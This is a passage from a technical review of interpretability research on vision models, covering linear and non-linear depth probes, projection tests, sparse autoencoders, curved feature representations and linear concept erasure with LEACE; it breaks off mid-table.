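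Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every distinct word had a randomly chosen tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*.

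| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, the MLP raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but it also raised accuracy on the control from 82.4% to 93.0%. So a gain of a few points from a non-linear probe doesn't by itself show that the features encode the property non-linearly. Zhou and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang but report no control task in their main text.

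Depth has no equivalent of a distinct word, so a control would need some other structure. Patch position is a good candidate, since in a room the bottom of the picture is usually closer than the top. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a language-model study, has two controls that one could adapt. One gives every example at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the true labels among examples at the same position. For depth, the second control would swap true distances between images while keeping each at its place in the picture. A probe could then learn the average depth at each position but nothing about the particular room. If the MLP beat the linear probe by as much on the shuffled distances as on the real ones, its advantage would come from reading position.

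A small experiment in *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) suggests that this is a real possibility. Sanghavi probed depth on NYU in a Base-sized vision transformer trained to classify images, and in a copy with random weights. The trained network's best average error was 0.875 metres. The random one still reached about 1.07 metres, which Sanghavi attributes to position. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP at the random network's input layer cut the error from 1.195 to 1.123 metres. That 6% gain can't come from anything the network had learned. In the random network's deeper layers, the MLP did worse than the linear probe, so the effect isn't general.

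*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe. If a representation clearly encodes each word's identity, the control task is easy and the probe looks unselective. A depth control based on position would have the same weakness, because vision transformers add a position vector to every patch. High accuracy on that control might only show that position is easy to read. The most useful measure is probably how much more the MLP gains on real distances than on shuffled ones, since both probes then receive the same position information.

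### Other comparisons of linear and non-linear probes

In Sanghavi's trained network, the linear probe predicted depth better than the MLP, the opposite of the result for Zhou and colleagues' models. The probe had 769 parameters and a best average error of 0.875 metres, while the MLP had 197,000 parameters and a best average error of 0.920 metres. Sanghavi infers that depth lies in a linear subspace. But an MLP can imitate a linear probe, so its larger error must come from its training, and Sanghavi attributes it to overfitting on the 675 training images. An overfitted MLP can miss a non-linear signal as well as a linear one, so it is safer to conclude only that this MLP found nothing extra with this amount of data.

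*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found the same difficulty with text. An MLP did worse than a linear classifier on simple word-count vectors, but on the text side of CLIP, it slightly raised the score for spatial relations, from 0.066 to 0.086.

For image classification, MLP probes improve only modestly on linear ones, and not always. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measured how much information probes could recover from models after attempts to make them forget part of their data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an MLP recovered 86.7% against a linear probe's 83.3% for one model and 93.5% against 90.2% for another, but for a third it recovered less than the linear probe, 87.1% against 88.1%. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tried linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers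 on DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet-50, and found diminishing returns from more complex probes.

*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) started from the observation that a linear probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, made much larger errors for high-intensity physical events than for moderate ones. A two-layer MLP and a small transformer had the same problem. This suggests that the features barely distinguish the intense cases, although failed probes can't prove that the information is absent.

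Other changes to the readout can also produce gains this small. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained linear 256-bin heads on the "Small" DINOv2 and raised depth accuracy on NYU from 76.9% to 77.6% by reading the features from the same frozen weights at a finer resolution. In Zhou and colleagues' table, the MLP's gain on DINOv2 is 1.7 points, with no measure of spread over repeated runs. Depth in DINOv2 seems to be mostly readable by a linear probe, whereas detecting whether two patches show the same object needed a probe that multiplies coordinates.

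### How many directions the linear probe needs

Zhou and colleagues next examined the linear probe. They took the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ of its trained weights, kept the first k columns of V, and replaced each patch's features z by zV_kV_kᵀ. They passed the result to the original probe without retraining it. For comparison, they repeated this with k random directions and with the residual z − zV_kV_kᵀ.

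With k = 32, MAE's features kept more than 98% of its linear probe's accuracy on the full features. DINOv2's accuracy leveled off only at k of 64 or more. The random and residual features both scored below 0.18 in every model.

These numbers are very small beside the 4,096 dimensions of the features partly because W has only 256 rows, so 256 directions always suffice. A probe that outputs depth as one number, as Sanghavi's does, needs just one direction, however the model encodes depth. The value of k therefore depends on the binned readout as well as on the features.

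It also depends on the order of the directions. A singular value measures how strongly the probe responds to a direction, not how much the features vary along it. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 5 and the features vary along it by 0.1, while another has a singular value of 1 and the features vary by 3. The first changes the scores by 0.5 and the second by 3, yet the decomposition ranks the first higher. An ordering that accounted for how much the features vary might reach the same accuracy with a smaller k, and might change the comparison between models.

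The results also fit awkwardly with the claim that DINOv2 compresses depth into few dimensions while MAE disperses it, because MAE needs fewer directions relative to its own maximum. Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that only coarse geometry, which takes few directions, is linearly readable in MAE, while DINOv2 offers finer detail. Their example images support this. DINOv2's predictions show a coherent room at k = 8, whereas MAE's need 64 directions or more to show basic object outlines. The layer-by-layer results favour DINOv2 more clearly. In DINOv2, eight directions do nearly as well as the full linear probe up to layer 11 and fall behind from about layer 12, whereas MAE loses accuracy at k = 8 from the start. In all three models, though, 64 or 128 directions are nearly as good as the full probe at almost every layer.

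To find which layers contribute most, Zhou and colleagues split each singular direction into its four layer blocks and added up the squared lengths, weighted by the squared singular values.

| Layer | DINOv2 | iBOT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2% | 26.9% | 19.5% |
| 12 | 35.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 18 | 36.7% | 22.4% | 32.7% |
| 24 | 10.3% | 22.3% | 19.4% |

This "energy" is the sum of the squared probe weights on each layer, as a share of the total, so it depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature in layer 24 and halving the probe's weights on it would leave all the predictions unchanged, but the layer's sum of squared weights would fall to a quarter, and DINOv2's figure for that layer would drop from 10.3% to about 2.8%. Unless the layers have similar scales, the percentages don't measure how much each layer contributes to the prediction.

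Separate probes on single layers don't have this problem, and their depth accuracy was also highest before DINOv2's last layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 18 for surface normals (the direction a surface faces), layer 21 for depth, and layer 24 for labelling objects. In Sanghavi's smaller network, depth readings were likewise best at layer 8 of 12 and much worse at the end.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the linear probe from three random starting points and compared the resulting subspaces. For DINOv2, the similarity was above 0.93 for k up to 16, so the leading directions depend little on the starting point. At k of 64 and above, similarity was low, which they read as a lack of stable geometric signal in the later directions. But if separate runs reach the same accuracy through different directions, the features may instead hold overlapping copies of the information, with each run using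 a different copy. A frozen probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a frozen head can reveal

Zhou and colleagues interpret the low score of the residual as a sign that the top k directions contain the linearly readable geometry. Leaving out any constant terms, the probe's scores for the residual are

(z − zV_kV_kᵀ)Wᵀ = σ_{k+1}(z·v_{k+1})u_{k+1}ᵀ + … + σ₂₅₆(z·v₂₅₆)u₂₅₆ᵀ

where v_m and u_m are the m-th columns of V and U, and σ_m is the m-th singular value. The residual reaches the probe only through singular directions beyond k. At k = 256 none are left, so the probe returns the same scores for every patch of every image, whatever the other 3,840 dimensions of the features contain. If those scores are all equal, evenly spaced bins give a depth of 5 metres everywhere, which counts as correct only for surfaces between 4 and 6.25 metres away. Very low accuracy is what one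 should expect from such a probe.

At smaller k the residual test is somewhat informative, because the remaining directions could have been enough for fair predictions. But it largely repeats the test of the kept features. The probe's scores for the kept part and the residual add up to its scores for the original features, so if the kept part reproduces the original scores, the residual contributes nothing.

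The random control has a similar weakness. Projecting onto k random directions out of 4,096 shrinks any score, on average, to k/4,096 of its size. For k = 128 that is 3%, with random error on top, and the frozen probe can't adjust to the smaller numbers. A new probe might do much better. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) trained new linear probes on a random 20% of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 and came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a small vision transformer, discarding 70% of the neurons preserved 90% of the accuracy. Random parts of a representation can therefore hold much information, but the result doesn't predict what 32 random directions would achieve, because those subsets still had over a hundred neurons and classifying CIFAR-10 images is easier than predicting depth.

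Sanghavi's experiment shows the role of the frozen probe most clearly, because the probe has only one direction. Removing that direction increased the depth error by 49–165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions made little difference at most layers. Without its direction, the probe outputs its constant term, the same number for every patch. The increase in error therefore depends only on how well that constant fits the data and how good the probe was before. Sanghavi suggests that the smaller increase at layer 6 may mean that depth is spread over more directions there, but the algebra doesn't support this. The error also rose smoothly as Sanghavi removed more of the direction, but this doesn't show a graded encoding, since the probe's output moves in a straight line towards the constant. Removing a random direction was bound to have little effect, because a random direction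 in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with the probe's. Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation doesn't prove that the model needs the direction, only that the probe does.

A second experiment in Sanghavi's paper avoids this circularity by letting the network's later layers process the edit. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced one image's component along the probe's direction with the other's. The depth probe at layer 9 registered 76% of a change made at layer 8, while the probe at layer 2 registered 12% of a change made at layer 1. Sanghavi concludes that later layers partly recompute depth. However, each layer's probe has its own direction, so even if the change passed through intact, the next probe would register less of it wherever the two directions differed.

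*Unlearning* is meant to make a model forget a class of images. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four unlearning methods reduced an image model's accuracy on the forgotten class to almost exactly zero, but new linear probes on the resulting models' features recognised the class 70–83% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 45% on a model retrained without the class, so much of the recovery, though not all, points to leftover information. Unlearning changes the network's weights and projection doesn't, but in both cases the failure of an old readout is weak evidence that a new one would fail too.

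### Testing what the projection leaves behind

Two invented encodings show how a frozen probe can fail while depth remains. In the first, z = (d + n, n), where depth d and another variable n are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 0.25. The probe with weights (1, −1) reads d exactly. Projecting out its direction leaves d/2 + n in both coordinates, from which a new linear probe can still explain half the variance in d. In the second, z = (d, s, sd), where s is +1 or −1 at random. A linear probe reads d from the first coordinate. After that coordinate is removed, no linear probe can predict d, but an MLP can multiply the other two coordinates and recover d exactly, since s² = 1.

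| Encoding | Old probe on the residual | New linear probe | New MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d + n, n) | Constant output | Explains 50% | Explains 50% |
| (d, s, sd) | Constant output | Explains 0% | Explains 100% |

Testing the complement would therefore mean training a new linear probe and a new MLP on the residual features for several values of k. If the linear probe did well, the first decomposition would have missed some of the linearly readable depth. If only the MLP did well, the complement would hold depth in a non-linear form, the result that matters most for the limits of linear interventions. If both failed, that would support Zhou and colleagues' reading, at least for probes of that size.

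The experiment would also need a control that trains new probes on features with k *random* directions removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows why, using language models. In two of three cases, random projections harmed performance on the model's main task more than an older method for removing a chosen property did, so the harm from that method could not be attributed to the loss of the property.

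None of this is very demanding. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) used almost the same set-up, with NYU images and 256 depth bins, and trained new linear probes on CLIP's features after removing selected groups of them. In their main text, Zhou and colleagues pass the residual only through the frozen probe. They say their supplement covers surface normals, two further datasets, the smaller Base models, implementation details and figures on stability, but they don't mention retraining probes on the residual.

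The study's projections show that a few dozen directions are sufficient for nearly all of the linear probe's accuracy. This supports one of its practical suggestions, that a depth predictor could work from a low-dimensional input. But the projections don't show that those directions are necessary, so removing them might not erase depth.

The paper gives no direct evidence on non-linear interventions either. The remark that the method "struggles to unroll highly non-linear feature entanglements" appears in its limitations paragraph. Zhou and colleagues did not show that projection fails on a constructed case with known non-linear entanglement, or compare projection with a non-linear edit. They name "non-linear topological interventions" as future work but do not specify what these would be.

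## Whether the features of vision models are linear or curved

A linear probe reads depth well from DINOv2, but a probe with distance bins could do so whether the model encoded distance along a line or a curve. One reason to expect linear encodings is that the parts of a transformer that read a representation begin by multiplying it by a matrix. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) formalizes this observation as a theorem. The evidence for curved encodings comes mostly from decomposing representations into component features.

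### The argument from linear reading

The argument has five steps:

1. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, and later layers read from that sum.
2. They read it through matrices. An attention head multiplies every token by a matrix before passing its content on, and a language model multiplies its final vector by another matrix to score each possible next word.
3. The matrices are the same for every input.
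4. A feature that passes through such a matrix therefore has fixed weights w for which z·w depends only on the feature's value, in every context.
5. Two inputs with the same value can then differ only at right angles to w, so everything relevant to the feature lies in one fixed subspace.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three, because a matrix can also pass on information that yields the feature only after a later non-linear step. Saurez and colleagues instead make step 4 part of a definition, calling a feature *communicable* only if a linear readout recovers it in every context. The theorem therefore applies to linearly readable features but doesn't establish which features are linearly readable.

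Step 5 is also too strong. In the earlier example of umbrellas and doors, a probe with weights (1, 1) reads openness exactly, so the theorem applies and its subspace is the line through (1, 1). But projecting out that line leaves (0.5, −0.5) for an open umbrella and (−0.5, 0.5) for a closed one. The part at right angles to the line still depends on openness, although the proof treats it as irrelevant. The theorem guarantees a fixed direction for reading the feature. Steering and erasure need the feature to move the representation along that direction, which the theorem does not guarantee.

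Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual output matrix, which is linear, with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. An ordinary output matrix with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy, so with one in place the probe could not have failed.

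All their other experiments use language models, and some vision models resemble the exception more than the rule. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that both of DINOv2's training objectives pass the final vectors through an MLP, which users of the model later discard. The theorem doesn't require those vectors to be linearly readable, so the fact that linear probes work so well on them is an empirical finding.

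### Features that a later non-linearity extracts

Each unit in a transformer layer's MLP computes a weighted sum of the token's coordinates and then sets a negative result to zero, or does something similar. Two such units, one for a + b and one for −a − b, are enough to compute the earlier interaction c = ab, which equals |a + b| − 1. A layer with these units can use c even though no linear readout of its input can recover it.

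The layer read its input through a fixed subspace, the line through (1, 1). Projecting out that line would stop these two units from computing c, but c could still be computed from a − b, since it equals 1 − |a − b|. Reading through a subspace also doesn't restrict the model much. In the Large vision transformer, each MLP has 4,096 units for 1,024 coordinates, so the directions it reads can span the whole space.

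Once the layer has computed c, it can add c to the token along a dedicated direction, so the same feature is an interaction at one layer and a linear direction at the next. Fel, Wang and colleagues found directions in DINOv2's last layer that probably arose this way. These directions are active on patches away from an object, such as a rabbit, but only if the object is somewhere in the image, and they stop being active when the experimenters remove it. A single direction in the last layer therefore represents two conditions together, that the object is in the image and that it is not at this patch.

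Attention can also use features non-linearly. A head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying projections of the two, much like the quadratic probe that detected whether two patches showed the same object. Saurez and colleagues exclude this kind of use from their theorem. They also do not specify when a feature's subspace is a single direction and when it is larger, so a circle of hues inside its own plane satisfies the theorem.

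### Testing linearity with sparse autoencoders

Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to search for features without naming them in advance. An SAE is a small network that processes a representation z in two steps:

h = ReLU(zW + b),  ẑ = hD

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so h is a list of non-negative activations, and training keeps most of them at or near zero. Each row of D, the *dictionary*, is a direction, and the reconstruction ẑ is the sum of these rows weighted by h. The dictionary usually has many more rows than z has coordinates. In these terms, the linear representation hypothesis is that there is a dictionary whose directions are nearly perpendicular, with only a few active at once.

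Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 directions on the Base version of DINOv2, whose tokens have 768 coordinates, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. With only eight directions active per token, the SAE explained more than 88% of the variance, which is good evidence that tokens are roughly sparse sums of directions. But the directions were less perpendicular than the hypothesis predicts. They were random at the start of training, and training increased the number of closely aligned pairs.

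Other pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. These fit linearity well, because h can't be negative and so a single feature with positive and negative values needs two opposite rows. The closely aligned pairs are harder to reconcile with linearity, though the method may have produced some of them. It required every direction to be a weighted average of real tokens, and if all tokens share a common component, their averages share it too.

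In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, with three image datasets each. To score how interpretable a feature was, they had one model caption each square of a 4 × 4 grid on each image. A language model then guessed from the captions what the feature responded to and predicted its activations on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

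| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Overlap between directions | Variance explained | Mean interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.21–0.31 | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.75–1.00 | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.84–0.99 | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Chiaburu and colleagues point out that directions overlapped more strongly in the sparser SAEs, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But there are only three types of SAE, so this correlation is mainly a comparison of three training methods. The vanilla SAEs are also a poor test of the hypothesis. Half their features are active at any time, and for DINOv2 their overlap is 0.3146 on all three datasets, which suggests that training hardly moved the directions from a shared random start. Only the matching-pursuit SAEs are really sparse, and at least some of their directions nearly coincide.

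The low interpretability scores are weak evidence about whether the features are curved. Captions of image squares lose a lot of visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, and the comparison with human judges used 14 images and gave a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A direction could also be easy to describe even if it covered a short stretch of a curve.

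Object categories provide better evidence for single directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) looked for SAE features in DINOv2 that were active on all the ImageNet classes under one heading of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Of 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99% of their heading, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. At layer 36, 90 features exactly matched a group of several classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Such features are a small share of the dictionary, but far more common than chance would predict. However, categories are also the features least likely to need a curve, because they don't vary continuously.

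The evidence is less clear for finer attributes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared SAE features from CLIP and DINOv2 with human labels, and tested them on pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird's belly pattern. Small groups of features matched the labels better than the best single feature did. Larger dictionaries improved the match further, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. If "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, that would be compatible with linearity. But a curved attribute would also split, into features that each cover a stretch of the curve, and the matching scores alone don't distinguish these two cases.

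### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a different description of DINOv2, in which each token is a sum of weighted averages of landmark vectors. If the model had separate groups of landmarks for animals, colours and depth, the token for a patch of brown rabbit would be the sum of three weighted averages, one from each group. The weights in each group are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible averages fill a *convex* region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They call this description the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another.

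Unlike a direction, a feature of this kind can be increased only up to a point. Moving a token towards the rabbit landmark makes it more rabbit-like until it reaches the landmark, and moving it further in the same direction takes it out of the rabbit region.

The theoretical motivation for the proposal is that attention computes such mixtures. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. But the proposal requires landmarks that many images share. A head computes its vectors from the tokens of the current image, so they differ between images. The layer's MLP doesn't compute averages.

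The experimental support is also weaker than it looks. Paths that went from one neighbouring DINOv2 token to the next stayed close to real tokens, but this was almost guaranteed because the paths were made of real tokens. Straight lines between pairs of tokens soon moved away from all real tokens. This seems to conflict with the proposal, because a sum of convex regions is convex and should contain every such line. The result is still consistent with the proposal if different tokens use different groups of landmarks, or if real tokens are too sparse in the region for a line to pass near them.

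In another test, ten landmarks fitted separately to each image reconstructed that image's tokens with lower error than the SAE. However, the SAE had to use the same dictionary for every image. Ten landmarks span a flat space of nine dimensions, and the best-fitting nine-dimensional flat space would reconstruct the tokens at least as well. The result therefore shows that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, but not what shape they form there.

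Fel, Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they prove that the representations at one layer can't identify the regions uniquely. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles that point in opposite directions. Three features with two landmarks each could therefore produce the same set of tokens as two features with three landmarks each. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between the two.

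### Sums of points on manifolds

In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, the parts of the sum can be curved:

z = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each mᵢ is a point on one manifold, such as a circle of hues, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one input. Each manifold lies in a k-dimensional linear subspace, with k = 2 for a circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to one direction per feature.

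An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of at most k dictionary directions reconstructs every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this happens when three conditions hold: some k directions span the manifold's subspace, the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine as large as

1/(2k − 1).

For a circle, the limit on overlap is 1/3, so all directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. For a manifold in three dimensions, it is 1/5, or about 78 degrees. If other directions overlap more strongly with the k needed directions, they can replace the needed ones, and the reconstruction no longer has to use the same k directions everywhere.

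The proof replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealized one. Non-negative activations further limit a real SAE because two directions can then reach only the wedge between them, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

When a dictionary has directions to spare, the SAE may *tile* the manifold instead, with different directions active on different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms:

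- *Shattering*: each stretch has its own direction, and the directions are rarely active together.
- *Dilution*: several redundant directions are active at each point, and no small group covers the whole manifold.

Directions that tile a circle at 30-degree intervals have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their neighbours, so a finely tiled dictionary violates the overlap condition. Tiling would explain the nearly coinciding directions in the vision SAEs, though they could have other causes.

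Tiling also explains why turning up one dictionary feature can push a representation off the manifold. Suppose the directions sit at every 30 degrees and the current hue is at 60 degrees, or (0.5, 0.87). Adding the 90-degree direction, (0, 1), gives (0.5, 1.87). This point is at 75 degrees and is almost twice as far from the centre as any real hue. Adding more of the 90-degree direction brings the angle closer to 90 degrees without reaching it, and makes the vector longer. The edit works only if one also removes the 60-degree direction, which leaves (0, 1).

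This theory doesn't depend on language, but the experiments involve no vision model, only synthetic data and the language model Llama 3.1-8B. The synthetic data contained 48 manifolds of eight shapes in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time. SAEs captured these manifolds best with about four active directions. In Llama, adding dictionary directions kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after they outnumbered its dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as dilution. For calendar years, some directions were active for years with a particular last digit and others for years in a particular decade.

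### Curved features in vision models

The best-known candidate for a curved feature in vision is the orientation of a curve in the image. InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, has neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found SAE features that fill several gaps between those ranges. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports similar detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, each active at a specific angle and together spanning all angles. This tiling of orientations therefore occurs in two quite different architectures.

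*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) reassembled the pieces in InceptionV1 with an SAE whose basic unit is a *block*, a group of directions that are active together in any proportions, positive or negative. On synthetic sums of manifolds, blocks recovered 93–97% of each manifold's variance, against 53% for an ordinary SAE. In InceptionV1, a single block was active for curves of every orientation. As the orientation rotated through a full turn, the block's contribution traced a closed loop made up of several waves. A wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the contribution's variance, one with two cycles for 18%, and one with three for 12%.

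The extra waves matter for erasure. Ignoring their different sizes, the loop is

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ).

Suppose one removes the first two coordinates, the plane that holds most of the variance. If all orientations are equally common, no linear probe can predict cos θ from the remaining four. But an MLP can, because

cos θ = cos 3θ cos 2θ + sin 3θ sin 2θ.

Erasing the orientation completely would mean removing all six dimensions. A projection can still do that exactly, provided that no other feature shares them.

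Fel, Jacobs and colleagues regard the many separate SAE features as an artifact of the SAE rather than a property of the network. But the network's own neurons also respond to narrow ranges, so some of the fragmentation comes from the network itself. The same activity can be described as a set of narrow detectors or as one winding loop.

The DINOv3 results concern dimension more than curvature. Describing a token to a fixed accuracy took fewer bits with blocks of two to four directions than with single directions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Part of the saving comes from having fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 8 of 10,000 blocks are active takes about 91 bits, while specifying 24 of 30,000 single directions takes about 278. Three linear features that always appeared together would bring the same saving, so a three-dimensional block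 need not contain a curve.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found a block in DINOv3 whose length followed the brightness of the scene, consistently across the objects. This is linear behavior, because a linear feature's vector grows longer as the feature becomes more intense.

A feature's shape can also change from layer to layer. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained linear decoders on DINOv2 to find each patch's position in the image. In early layers, the decoders located patches almost perfectly, and their weight vectors spanned many dimensions. By the last layers, the decoders could no longer identify the exact patch, and their weight vectors lay close to a plane. This suggests that the model replaces something like a separate label for each position with two nearly linear coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical.

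*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) uses "curvature" in a different sense, to mean how sharply the representation of a video changes direction from frame to frame. By this measure, the outputs of two vision transformers, one trained with DINO, were more curved than the raw pixels. This doesn't show that any single feature is curved, because the representation also changes direction when several straight features change at different times.

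### How far the two positions conflict

Whether the curve-orientation loop counts as linear depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis one holds. It satisfies the version that gives each feature a fixed subspace, which Engels and colleagues stated and which follows from Saurez and colleagues' argument. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues build this version into their method by making every block a linear subspace. The loop violates additive linearity, so, as with the circle of hues, a linear operation can remove or swap the feature, but a fixed vector can't steer it.

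On features like this, the two positions agree about the facts and differ only in terminology. They would conflict in substance over features that have no fixed subspace of their own, but the sum-of-manifolds model and the linear hypothesis both exclude such features, because both describe a representation as a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. If openness has one direction for umbrellas and another for doors, neither model can represent this, since no sum of an openness part and an object part gives the right vectors, even if the parts are curved.

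Existing evidence suggests that vision encoders contain such features. The sums of concept averages that Uselis and colleagues tested left much of the variance unexplained, and curves inside separate subspaces can't account for the remainder. For lighting, however, the evidence suggests otherwise, because the lighting block tracked brightness across twelve different objects. A more direct test would fit a block to an attribute using some object classes, then check whether removing or swapping that block changes only that attribute in classes not used for the fit.

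## Erasing a concept: what linear methods guarantee and what non-linear methods add

Concept erasure applies the remove operation with the aim that no probe trained after the edit can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Researchers use it to strip attributes such as gender from representations before sharing them, and to test whether a model's output depends on a concept. A single matrix multiplication achieves this aim exactly for linear probes. Most methods that target non-linear probes rely on repeated training, and their success is harder to verify.

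### Linear guardedness and equal means

The main theorem in *LEACE* is that a set of representations linearly guards a concept exactly when the mean representation is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept c that is 0 or 1, this means that a linear probe that scores each representation z as z·w plus a constant has the same average score for both values of c.

Suppose first that the two groups have the same mean representation. Because the probe is linear, its average score over a group is its score on the group's mean, so both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, any convex loss averaged over a group is at least the loss at that average score. The probe therefore does no better than guessing that score for every input.

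Now suppose that no linear probe beats the best constant guess under the logistic loss, the usual loss for training a classifier. The best constant guess is p, the share of images with c = 1. Starting from that guess, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is

average of (p − c)z = p(μ − μ₁),

where μ is the mean of all representations and μ₁ is the mean of those with c = 1. If μ₁ differed from μ, a small change in the weights would lower the loss, and a linear probe would beat the constant guess after all. So μ₁ = μ, and the mean for c = 0 must equal μ too.

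The theorem covers all linear probes, which no experiment could do. But it applies to the data used to compute the means, and the means of new images will differ slightly. He and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. After LEACE erased an attribute, new linear probes ranked an unseen face with that attribute above one without it 54–55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

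### The closed-form eraser

Many linear maps make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values this simplifies to

r(z) = z − tδ, with t = (z − μ)Σ⁻¹δᵀ / (δΣ⁻¹δᵀ),

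where δ is the difference between the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The number t measures how far an image lies along the concept, and the eraser subtracts t copies of δ. Two points that differ by exactly δ have values of t that differ by 1, so the two means coincide afterwards. The eraser measures along Σ⁻¹δᵀ but subtracts along δ, and in general these are different directions. For a concept with k values, it removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

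The best-known earlier method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions of its weights, and repeats with a new classifier. It can need many rounds because a classifier's weights don't have to point along the difference between the class means. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional representations. After 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions for the 18 parts of speech.

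Removing too much can mislead a researcher who wants to know what a model uses. Using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A researcher who used only the older eraser would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

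### What survives when the means are equal

The theorem concerns only class means, so classes can still differ in other ways after erasure. For example, when the concept is the product of two signs, c = ab, its two classes have the same mean from the start, so LEACE would leave it untouched.

A difference in spread also survives linear erasure. Suppose one coordinate is normally distributed around zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. No linear probe can use this difference. But if the classes are equally common, a classifier that predicts c = 1 whenever the value is more than 1.57 from zero is right 74% of the time.

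LEACE can even make a concept easier to recover non-linearly. In the earlier example z = (a, b), each feature has its own axis and the two agree in 90% of images. The means for a differ by δ = (2, 1.6) and the formula gives t = a/2, so the erased representation is (0, b − 0.8a).

| a | b | Share of images | b − 0.8a |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
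| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 |

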